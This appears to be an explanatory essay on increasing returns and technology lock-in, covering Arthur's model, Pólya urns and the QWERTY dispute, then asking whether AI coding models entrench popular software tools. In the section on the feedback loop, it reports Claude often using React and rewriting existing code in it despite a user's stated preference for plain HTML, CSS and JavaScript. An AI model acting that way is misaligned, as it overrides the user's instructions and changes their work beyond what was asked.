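Even when agents opened the library, they mostly searched for what they already expected to find. Between 64 and 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, and only 16 to 20% shared a word with the task. In one run at low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna searched a text-search library for "Stemmer", a tool that reduces words to their roots. It read only the first 100 lines of results, wrongly concluded that the library had no such feature, and scored zero. All six attempts at higher effort found the feature and scored between 79 and 96. For a tool that has recently changed, putting the exact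 command or function in the prompt is therefore safer than telling the agent where the documentation is.

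## The economics of increasing returns and lock-in

A product with few users can stay behind even when many people would be happy with it, because each person's choice can change its value to others. The standard case in economics is diminishing returns, in which a product becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first, which leaves room for other sources of energy. Under increasing returns, each new adopter makes the product more attractive to the next. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, and engineers improve a machine as they gain experience with it.

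In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur worked out how increasing returns affect competition. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, and it now has more than 12,000 citations.

### Two technologies and two types of adopter

In Arthur's model, technologies A and B do the same job. People arrive one at a time, choose one and keep it for good. Half of them are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the other half are of type S and naturally prefer B. They arrive in random order. What each person gets from a technology is its natural value to them plus a bonus for every earlier adopter:

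| Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are the bonuses per adopter. As *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows, a person of type S gives up B and chooses A when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

Suppose that type S values A at 8 and B at 10, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. Type S then switches to A once A leads by more than 2/0.1 = 20 adopters. At a lead of 21, for example, A's extra users add 2.1, which outweighs type S's natural preference of 2 for B. If type R has the opposite preference, valuing A at 10 and B at 8, it switches to B once B leads by more than 20.

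While neither technology is that far ahead, everyone follows their natural preference. A's lead rises by one when an R arrives and falls by one when an S arrives. The two are equally likely, so the lead follows a fair random walk. Such a walk eventually reaches any finite distance from its start, so one technology is certain to reach a lead of 21. This takes 21² = 441 adopters on average, if people who are exactly indifferent follow their natural preference. If A gets there first, the next S also chooses A, which raises the lead to 22 and gives the following S an even stronger reason to do the same, so nobody chooses B again.

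Without increasing returns, the market ends up evenly split. If earlier adopters add nothing to the payoff, the lead still wanders but becomes small compared with the market. After 10,000 adopters its standard deviation is 100, and a lead of that size puts A's share only half a percentage point from 50%. If earlier adopters reduce the payoff, people switch to whichever technology is behind, which keeps the lead small.

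### Unpredictable, inflexible and possibly inefficient

Someone who knew every payoff in the example could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. The winner depends on the order people arrive, which Arthur treats as a set of "historical small events", meaning events too minor for an observer to know about. A and B start with equal chances, but if A gets 10 ahead, its chance of winning rises to (10 + 21)/42, or about 74%.

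Arthur calls the outcome inflexible because a small subsidy cannot change it after lock-in. When A leads by 100, its extra users are worth 10, so a subsidy for B must exceed 8 to persuade type S and 12 to persuade type R. Both figures rise by 0.1 with each new adopter. At the start, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 would persuade everyone to choose B, and the government could end it after 21 adopters. Arthur therefore recommends acting early if a government clearly favours one technology. He warns, however, that it may be hard to know how good a technology will become, and that exploring many of them is expensive.

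The winner can also be the worse choice. Suppose type R only slightly prefers A, valuing it at 10 and B at 9. Type R now switches to B once B leads by more than 10. B has the higher average natural value (9.5 compared with 9), but A still wins about 34% of the time (11/32).

Arthur also shows that the outcome can be inefficient without chance, using identical adopters who choose between technologies that improve at different rates. Suppose A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 plus 0.3 for each. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. The person who arrives after 100 others gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if the others had all chosen it.

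Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. If the bonus in the main example stopped growing at 15 adopters, it could never exceed 1.5, which is too little to outweigh a natural preference of 2, so A and B would share the market. Differences between users can have a similar effect. Arthur notes that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

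Some assumptions in Arthur's model make lock-in more likely. Adopters cannot delay their choice or change it later, and no company owns either technology, so none can cut its price to build an early lead. Arthur made these assumptions for simplicity, and wrote that it remained to be shown whether any part of the real economy behaves this way.

### The Pólya urn

Arthur's barriers are sharp because everyone of a given type switches at the same lead. Popularity has a more gradual effect in a Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls settles at a different level each time the experiment is run. With this starting point, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

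The urn represents a market in which newcomers choose each product in proportion to its existing users. To make popularity more or less powerful, we can raise each number of users to a power β:

chance that the next person chooses A = n_A^β / (n_A^β + n_B^β)

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes what happens for different values of β when the products are equally good. The middle column below is for a market where A has 60% of the users.

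| β | Chance that the next person chooses A | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares, whatever the starting point |
| 1 | 60% | A lasting split that depends on chance |
| 2 | 69% | One product takes over, and chance decides which |

When β is greater than 1, the losing product eventually stops gaining users, and even a small lead can make the winner fairly predictable. For example, if two equally good products have 2,000 users between them and β = 2, a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review implies that a split of 1,013 to 987 gives the leader about an 84% chance of taking over. Chung, Handjani and Jungreis proved in *Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem* that when β is above 1, one product still dominates even if some new users start a new product instead of choosing an existing one.

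Now suppose one product is twice as attractive, so its term in the formula is doubled. With β = 0.5, it ends up with 80% of the market. With β = 1, its share approaches 100%, though this would take a very long time if its advantage were small. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* includes a theorem that the favoured colour also takes over in a closely related urn. With β = 2, the worse product can win, and it probably will if it already has more than two-thirds of a large market.

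In this model, therefore, a clearly worse product can keep its lead forever only if popularity attracts people more than proportionally. β is hard to measure in a real market, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky point out that such feedback functions are usually hypothetical.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known alleged case of lock-in to an inferior product is the standard typewriter keyboard, which economists know mainly from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). On early typewriters, the metal arms that printed the letters tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jamming, and in 1873 the gunmaker Remington took over production and completed the QWERTY layout.

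QWERTY's early lead was small. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Inventors were developing typewriters without the arms that jammed. Some of these had a rival layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row contained ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of armless machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

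David's explanation centres on touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching machine. As employers bought more QWERTY machines, typists had more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave employers more reason to buy QWERTY machines. Typists also found it hard to relearn their skill, while manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, so it was more profitable to adapt the machines to the typists.

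None of this requires QWERTY to be inferior, but David argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence concerned a layout that August Dvorak, an American professor, introduced in the 1930s. He wrote that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would repay its cost within ten days of full-time work.

### The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard

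The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in *Reason* magazine. They had trouble finding the Navy study that so many writers relied on, but eventually located a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International.

The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard. After 83 hours of practice, their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28% from 29 words a minute. Liebowitz and Margolis found several problems with this comparison, which seems to favour Dvorak strongly.

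The report did not explain how the Navy chose either group. It gave intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group, whose dexterity was well above average. Typists with those scores should have started out much faster than 32 words a minute, so they may have had unusual room for improvement on any keyboard.

The Navy also measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, but used averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. The QWERTY typists had already improved by the fourth test, so averaging raised their measured starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that this alone cut the group's measured improvement by almost half.

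The study was probably not independent either. Earle Strong, a professor who tested keyboards for the US government, reported that Dvorak himself had conducted it. Dvorak owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 in research grants for earlier studies of the keyboard.

These flaws make the ten-day figure unreliable. They do not show that the two keyboards are equally good, since a badly designed study can still reach a correct conclusion. But the burden of proof falls on those who say the market chose wrongly, and the Navy study was their main evidence.

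### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a market failure. Economists use the term path dependence when an outcome depends on earlier events as well as on present conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, distinguish three degrees of it:

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists and does no harm | Someone parts their hair on the left for life |
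| Second | People regret a choice, but could not have known better when they made it | A factory installs the best machines available, and a better type appears a year later |
| Third | People are stuck with a worse outcome although a feasible and worthwhile way to avoid or correct it exists, or once existed | Everyone drives on the left, although everyone prefers the right and could change over cheaply |

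Only third-degree path dependence is an error that someone could have remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the other two degrees are common but do not consider them inefficient, because nobody could have done better with the knowledge and options available. To show market failure, a critic therefore has to identify a practical remedy whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it.

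Liebowitz and Margolis classify David's claim about the QWERTY keyboard as third-degree path dependence. If retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself in ten days, millions of people were missing an easy gain. David blamed this on "decentralized decision making", which implies that a central decision could have fixed it.

David did explain that employers might not pay for retraining because they could lose the benefit if the typist left for another job. But this explanation fits poorly with his ten-day figure, since an employer would recover the cost if the typist stayed only ten days after the training. Typists could also have paid for it themselves and asked for higher wages. Such a quick return makes it harder to explain why nobody switched.

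Arthur's model can produce third-degree path dependence, but only if the people choosing could have known how each technology would develop. If nobody could have known that B would improve faster than A, the choice of A was second-degree path dependence.

### What later scholarship made of the dispute

David continued to reject his critics' account of typewriter history. Other scholars questioned whether QWERTY was an accident, arguing that it was an efficient solution to the mechanical problems of its time. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes David's article as the standard example of path dependence, despite sustained criticism.

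In 2009, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up experimental markets to test whether people would stay with an inferior product. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no such cases and concluded that the danger was mostly theoretical. This is useful evidence, but a small laboratory group can switch to a better product much more easily than millions of typists, employers and schools.

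QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a standard can outlast the problem it was designed to solve, but weak evidence that markets get stuck with seriously inferior products. The mathematics of lock-in does not depend on this example. Whether the mathematics describes a particular market is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer from history because each market develops only once.

### An experiment with parallel music markets

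In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this problem by creating several copies of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

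Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", in which every song started with no downloads. Participants saw only the counts from their own world, so each world developed its own hits. The researchers used the first group's downloads to measure each song's quality.

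The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for participants who saw the download counts.

Visible popularity made the market more unequal. The measure of inequality was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. Visible popularity also made success less predictable, in that a song's market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second version.

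The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because the experiment assigned participants to worlds at random, it gives strong evidence that seeing other people's choices can change which products succeed.

It is less clear why the effects were larger in the second version. The ranked list made popularity more obvious, but it also put popular songs at the top, where some participants may have started.

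Unlike the technologies in Arthur's model, the songs in the experiment did not become more useful when strangers downloaded them, and participants could download several, so they had little reason to settle on a single winner. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it, but their experiment did not test whether an early lead would last for years.

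A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether songs that falsely appeared popular would become popular. The researchers reversed the songs' popularity ranking, so the least downloaded songs appeared the most successful. Most songs then gained or lost downloads in line with their false ranking. But the market as a whole did not stay reversed, partly because the very best songs recovered.

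### When lock-in fails

A leading product is vulnerable when users can switch easily. Arthur's model assumes that people never switch, but in practice someone will switch if the expected gain over time exceeds the time and money spent switching. Suppose that a person types for two hours a day and needs 83 hours to retrain, as the Navy's typists did. If Dvorak is 20% faster, they will recover the time in about 250 working days. If it is 5% faster, they will need about 870. Whether staying with QWERTY is a mistake therefore depends heavily on the size of Dvorak's advantage, which is disputed.

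Switching costs can also explain which rival succeeds. In *Typing Errors*, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that users of Microsoft's DOS operating system could move to Windows without replacing their computers, whereas moving to Apple's Macintosh meant discarding much of their equipment. DOS's enormous lead did not prevent people from moving to Windows.

Converters weaken lock-in by letting users of one standard benefit from the users of another. In the worked example, suppose a converter gives each person a fraction c of the usual bonus for adopters of the other technology. The lead needed to win over people with the opposite preference rises from 20 to 20/(1 − c), which is 40 when c is 0.5 and 200 when c is 0.9. With a perfect converter (c = 1), no lead is large enough, so everyone can follow their natural preference.

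A converter helps only with the incompatibility it removes. The Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak's layout, so a typist no longer needed a special machine. But typists still needed hours of retraining, and David doubted that many people would use the switch.

Users can also escape by moving together. Imagine 1,000 people of type S who all use A, with a bonus that depends on how many people use a technology now. Each person gets about 108 from A. Anyone who moved to B alone would get about 10, but if they all moved together, each would get about 110. A government can sometimes organise this by law, as Sweden did when it switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. David notes that a system can win merely because buyers expect it to, so even without a law, a widespread belief that a rival will succeed could help it overturn the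 leader.

Finally, a rival can win by being much better. If A leads by 100 in the worked example, B can attract the next person only if its own value is at least 10 higher than A's. Large improvements have often succeeded in computing, where personal computers replaced mainframes for many purposes. Even in the Santa Fe Institute's examples of increasing returns, newcomers overtook established leaders, with Facebook passing Myspace and Google passing AltaVista.

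## Whether AI models entrench the software tools that are already popular

AI models could create increasing returns for software tools even if the tools' users never interact. Popular tools appear more often in training text, so models use them more reliably and choose them more often when the user doesn't specify a tool. Developers then publish the resulting code, which becomes training text for later models.

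There is good evidence that models write better code in widely used languages than in very rare ones, but much less that this has made popular tools harder to displace. Most adoption figures have other possible explanations, and some suggest the opposite.

### Two versions of the loop

The web developer Paul Kinlan argues in AI Focus' *dead framework theory* that React has become almost impossible to displace because models learn from a web full of React and then write more of it. He estimates that a new framework (a ready-made structure for building applications) needs at least 12 to 18 months to get into the training data, while React gains millions of sites.

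Kinlan also describes a feedback loop among toolmakers that does not depend on training data. Companies such as Replit and Bolt, which build applications from a user's description, use their system prompts to tell the model to build with React because their customers can maintain React code. The new React sites give other companies a reason to do the same. This loop should be easier to break, since a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

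A small test from February 2025 suggests that a product's design can matter more than the training data. *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption*, on vale.rocks, asked four chat services for a web app, three times each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o used React every time, along with Tailwind, a styling tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash always used plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the web's basic languages, and DeepSeek-V3 never used React. All four models had presumably learned from a lot of React code. But Claude and ChatGPT could show a working preview of a React app, and a leaked system prompt for Claude's preview feature mentioned both React and Tailwind.

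The same author had asked Claude, in the account settings, to use plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript by default. Claude often used React anyway and sometimes rewrote existing code in it. React's popularity in the training data could have overridden the user's preference, or, if the leaked prompt was genuine, Anthropic's instructions may have outranked it.

Kinlan's usage figures are hard to interpret. BuiltWith, a company that detects the technology behind websites, found 13 million new React sites in a year outside the million most popular sites. HTTP Archive, which covers far fewer sites but requires some evidence of use, showed React stalled at about 1.2 million. Kinlan suggests that many of BuiltWith's sites may be inactive, and he accepts that AI tools and React growing at the same time does not prove that one caused the other. Public source code probably matters more for training than finished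 React sites, which usually deliver compressed code that is hard to read. Millions of new sites therefore may not add much useful training text.

### Whether models write better code in popular languages

In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models handle popular programming languages better. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of the rich to get richer. Five models attempted 3,011 exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, once in each of nine languages, and LeetCode's own system judged the results. The table shows the share of exercises that each of three models solved in each language, along with the number of GitHub projects in that language that have more than 100 stars.

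| Language | Projects | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 64.5% | 45.6% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.6% | 45.5% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.6% | 41.7% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.0% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
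| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, did almost as well in Go as in Python, although Go has only a quarter as many projects. It did worse in C than in Go, though the two have similar numbers of projects. Beyond a certain amount of training text, more popularity seems to have made little difference to this model. The other models did noticeably worse in Go, Rust or both, so weaker models may need more examples. But by far the largest drop is in Erlang and Racket.

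The paper's summary obscures this pattern. Gu and colleagues compare the average for five popular languages (Python, C++, C, Java and JavaScript) with the average for the other four, but the gaps they report do not match their main results. The table below gives the reported gap, the gap recalculated from the main results, and the gap when only Go and Rust are counted as less popular, all in percentage points.

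| Model | Reported gap | Recalculated gap | Go and Rust only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3 | 35.6 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.5 | 31.6 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 26.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 28.9 | 22.4 | 14.3 |

The paper's claim that the gap between popular and niche languages reaches 58 to 95 points on hard exercises has a similar problem. The paper also reports that the top models solved 50 to 63% of those exercises in popular languages, so a gap of 95 points is impossible. The underlying counts do show that success rates fall more in niche languages as exercises get harder. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 89% on easy exercises to 59% on hard ones in Python, and from 49% to 5% in Erlang.

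### The near-zero scores in Erlang

Some of the Erlang scores are suspiciously low. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 exercises in Erlang, not even the 765 easy ones. Of its programs, 2,918 failed to compile, meaning the computer could not translate them into a form it could run, and the other 93 failed while running. Yet it solved 333 exercises in Racket, and four of the five models did better in Racket than in Erlang, even though Racket is less popular. Qwen3-Turbo had a similarly suspicious score in Rust, where it solved 2% of the exercises, compared with 33% in Go.

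The test setup could explain part of this. LeetCode expects a function with a particular name and inputs, but the prompt Gu and colleagues printed seems to supply only the language and the exercise's title and description. A model may recall the expected format for languages with many published LeetCode solutions but have to guess it for Erlang. A standalone Erlang program also normally starts by declaring a module, which might conflict with code that LeetCode adds. Finally, the researchers' software removed comments using different rules for each language, so a faulty rule could have damaged the programs in one language alone.

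Even so, DeepSeek-V3 solved 732 exercises in Erlang. Models are probably worse at Erlang than at Python, but it is unclear by how much. Repeating the Erlang exercises with LeetCode's starter code in the prompt would give a better estimate of the gap.

The exercises may also exaggerate the advantage of popular languages, because a model could have memorised published solutions. Gu and colleagues treat overlap between the exercises and the training data as a sign of a language's popularity. That is reasonable for predicting LeetCode scores, but a developer with a new problem has no published solution for the model to remember.

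More importantly, the models had no way to compile their programs and fix the errors, as coding agents routinely do. Most failures in the rare languages were compile errors, which usually come with a message about what went wrong. The five models also date from 2024 and 2025. Willison's experience with newer agents, which read documentation and test their own work, suggests that the disadvantage of rare languages has since shrunk.

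### Popular and less popular frameworks

Gu and colleagues also ran a test in which agents could correct their mistakes. They used Cursor and CodeBuddy with Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot with GPT-5, to build 17 ordinary applications, such as a system for booking cinema tickets. Each application had to use one of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter wrote no code and only passed error messages back to the agent.

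Three established combinations, built around Spring Boot, Express and Django, usually worked within one to three attempts. Two others, Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix, often took more than five attempts or never worked. FastAPI has more GitHub stars than Django (89,400 compared with about 85,000), so current popularity cannot explain why the Django combination did better than the FastAPI one. Django has far more questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow (over 100,000 compared with about 20,000). This fits the idea that the amount of text accumulated about a tool matters more than its current popularity, though the Django and FastAPI combinations also used different tools for the user interface.

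Gu and colleagues report that in another eight tasks, mainstream tools needed one or two rounds of correction and niche tools needed five to ten. They describe option A as mainstream and option C as niche, but in the printed prompt for one task, option A is Rust and option C is Python, so it is unclear which tools some of the results describe. They also write that models favoured Python and JavaScript even when other tools were more suitable. But the printed prompts told the agent exactly which tools to use, so this test could measure how well the agent used them and not which it preferred.

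Gu and colleagues call the extra work with less popular tools an "AI productivity tax". They acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from the advantages popular tools already had. Whether this extra work leads to lock-in also depends on how often people let the model choose the tool, and on whether the model uses the one they want when they specify it.

### An illustrative model of the loop

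The following model is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that tools A and B are equally good and that A has a share x of existing code. When users leave the choice open, an AI model trained on this code chooses A with probability

f(x) = x^g / (x^g + (1 − x)^g)

This is the same sharpening formula as before. With g = 2, a 60% share of the code becomes 69% of the choices.

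A share s of users name a tool, half of them naming A and half naming B. The model obeys with probability c and otherwise chooses as if the user had named nothing. A's share of the new code is therefore

new share = sc/2 + (1 − sc) × f(x)

Developers then train the next model on the new code, and the process repeats. If A and B start exactly level, they stay level. If A has a very small lead, sharpening multiplies it by g, and the obeyed requests reduce it by a factor of 1 − sc. The lead therefore shrinks over time only if

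(1 − sc) × g < 1

The table follows two markets in which A starts with 55% of the code. In both, g = 2 and 60% of users name a tool.

| | c = 0.95 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one round on a very small lead | Multiplies it by 0.86 | Multiplies it by 1.28 |
| A's share after one round | 54.3% | 56.3% |
| A's share after five rounds | 52.3% | 64.8% |
| A's share in the long run | 50% | 76% |

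Disobedience can therefore turn a self-correcting market into one that locks in a leader. The compliance rate is higher than c because a model that ignores a user's instruction may still pick the right tool by luck. At an even split, c = 0.6 means a compliance rate of 80%, and c = 0.95 means 97.5%.

The condition depends only on the product of s and c, which is the share of all choices that users effectively make themselves. To keep an even split stable, this share has to exceed 50% when g = 2 and 80% when g = 5. Recent agents follow most clear instructions, so c may already be close to 1. If so, the share of users who name a tool at all matters more. If only 40% do, a model with g = 2 will turn a small lead into a large one even if it follows every instruction.

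The result also relies on half of the requests always being for B, however far ahead A gets. If users instead name each tool in proportion to its share of the code, the multiplier becomes sc + (1 − sc)g. This is greater than 1 whenever g is greater than 1 and some choices are left to the model, so A eventually takes the whole market. Following instructions more often then slows A's rise but doesn't stop it. To keep a share of the market, B needs users who continue to choose it for their own reasons.

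Several other assumptions are unrealistic. Training only on new code makes the market move too fast, though including older code in the training data would not change the stability condition. Nobody has measured g for real tools, and it may well differ between them. Claude Code prefers Drizzle to the older Prisma, which suggests that models do not always amplify an established tool's lead. Agents that write their own code instead of using a library also break the loop, because they add no users to any of the competing tools.

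### How much new code comes from agents

Agents now produce enough code to have a large effect on future training data. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the year to September 2026. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an agent wrote the first draft of more than 40% of that month's pull requests, up from 17% in March. This came to 110 million pull requests. The true figure may be higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).

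These numbers measure activity, not the choice of tools. They generally include private projects, whose code may never reach a public training corpus. Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add new dependencies to existing projects, but the code agents write there could still favour established tools by adding more examples of them.

Amplifying's *Frameworks* (2026) shows which frameworks appeared in a sample of agents' pull requests from May and June 2026. React accounted for 22% of the pull requests that used a recognised framework, Next.js, which is built on React, for another 13%, and Svelte for 2%. Amplifying warns that these figures are not market shares, because it took equally large samples from agents that differ greatly in popularity. The study also has no matching sample of human work, so it can't show whether agents favour React more than people do.

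### TypeScript's rise

GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* argues that AI is already changing what developers use. Its main example is TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that lets programmers declare what kind of data each part of a program handles. In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on GitHub.

Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025* reports that TypeScript's contributors grew by 66% in a year, compared with 48% for Python and 25% for JavaScript. TypeScript had already been rising quickly the year before, although Linuxiac links that rise to AI as well. These figures do not prove that AI models entrench popular tools, because they do not show how fast TypeScript would have grown without AI.

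TypeScript's success is also poor evidence that AI entrenches whatever is most popular. The growth rates imply that TypeScript had about 1.6 million contributors a year earlier, while Python and JavaScript each had about 1.7 million, so the smallest of the three grew fastest. Models may have helped TypeScript because it suits AI-written code, or because much of what they learned about JavaScript also applies to it. Either would be an effect of AI, but one that overturned the existing ranking.

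Software was concentrated around a few tools before AI coding tools were in wide use. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) cites a 2019 analysis by Bommarito and Bommarito of 156 million import statements in Python packages, in which a few packages received most of the imports. More recently, It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that nearly 80% of new projects used six languages, though a figure for one year cannot show whether that share is rising.

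### Whether individual programmers use more tools

AI seems to lead individual programmers to use a wider variety of tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 80 million contributions to Python projects on GitHub. They found that using AI led programmers to try more libraries and combinations of libraries that were new to them.

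*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found something similar for programming languages. Before developers adopted Claude Code, they worked in an average of 0.90 languages a month. In the month of adoption, that average rose by 2.53. The increase fell to 1.23 the next month and 0.69 the month after, and faded towards zero within a year. Developers also started using 1.19 additional new languages in the adoption month, compared with 0.31 a month before.

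Part of this jump may occur because people install Claude Code when they are about to start a project in an unfamiliar language. The average of 0.90 also implies that developers recorded no language in many months, so some of the increase probably reflects more work rather than more variety in the same amount of work. The lack of any unusual trend before adoption makes the result more convincing, but it cannot rule out either explanation.

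Variety can also fall overall even as each person uses more tools. Suppose three programmers each use a different obscure library, and an AI model introduces all three to NumPy. Each programmer now uses two libraries instead of one, but NumPy's share of their combined library use rises from zero to half. Testing for entrenchment therefore requires measuring each tool's share of the whole market as well as the number of tools each person uses.

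### Evidence from package registries

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses registries, the public collections from which programmers download packages, to separate the effect of AI from earlier trends. For each of two dates, it fits a trend to the months before that date and measures how far later months depart from it. The dates are December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code.

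| Registry | Language | Yearly growth in new packages before December 2022 | Change in growth from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python | +25.8% | +19.5 points |
| crates.io | Rust | +33.5% | +121.6 points |
| RubyGems | Ruby | −16.5% | +118.2 points |

The creation of new packages accelerated much more in Rust, and in Ruby, where the number of new packages had been falling for years, than in Python. We might expect the opposite if AI mainly helped the most popular languages. The comparison is rough, because growth rates are more volatile in smaller registries. The fitted trend for RubyGems also drops steeply in February 2025 before it rises, so some of its growth only made up for that drop. A new package may also have no users, especially now that an agent can write one in minutes.

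Downloads from PyPI were already growing by about 58% a year before December 2022. When the analysis uses that date alone, the growth rate afterwards is only 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the years after ChatGPT's release could therefore credit AI with growth that began earlier. Many downloads are also automatic updates, which do not reflect anyone's choice of tool.

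In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) come closer to testing whether AI helps those who are already ahead. They studied 908,000 people whose GitHub projects publish packages, and measured a package's success by how many other packages came to depend on it. Some contributors are consistently more successful than others, and this lasting advantage grew after ChatGPT's release. But as an earlier group's careers progressed, it had grown by about the same amount. After subtracting the effect of career progression, the change was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.23).

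This is evidence against a large effect, but it concerns people rather than tools, and a popular package can become more entrenched even if its author's other work goes unnoticed. The data also end in 2025, before the surge in pull requests from agents.

Even without AI, popularity may influence people's choice of software less than it influenced choices in the music experiment. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), researchers artificially raised the visible popularity of some of 622 Python packages on GitHub and found no clear effect on downloads. A few packages with more than 100,000 downloads each made the averages imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The measurements also stopped in October 2023, when few AI agents were choosing packages for people.

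### What happens to the people who maintain open-source tools

AI could also protect established tools by reducing the supply of new ones. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren et al., 2026) models a market in which maintainers share software for free and earn a return when users engage with it, for example by reading its documentation. When an AI agent chooses and combines packages, the user may not know which ones it used. AI makes software easier to build but reduces maintainers' returns. In the model, a package eventually has to be better to be worth sharing, and fewer people share their packages.

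This mechanism is different from the training loop. It does not simply favour large projects, since popular packages also lose engagement, but it would still make it harder for new competitors to appear. The rise in new packages since February 2025 is evidence against that so far. It does not refute the model, because the model describes a long-run outcome and many of the new packages may be ones that nobody intends to maintain.

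AI may also help more with improving old tools than with creating new features. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) studied the five quarters between GitHub Copilot's launch and ChatGPT's release, when researchers could still compare projects with and without access to such a tool. Copilot increased contributions by 28 to 40%, and the paper suggests that AI may shift open-source work towards maintenance and refinement. If so, existing projects would improve faster than new ones appear. But Copilot then mostly completed code a programmer had started, whereas current agents can build a project from scratch, so this pattern may not have lasted.

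### A test based on training cutoffs

None of these studies isolates the effect of training data on a tool's adoption. A study could do so using models' training cutoff dates. Suppose a company replaces a model whose training data end in January with one whose data end in July. Tools released between February and June would appear only in the replacement's data, while tools released the previous autumn would appear in both models' data. If models drive adoption through their training data, growth in users should speed up more for the newer tools than for the older ones when the replacement launches.

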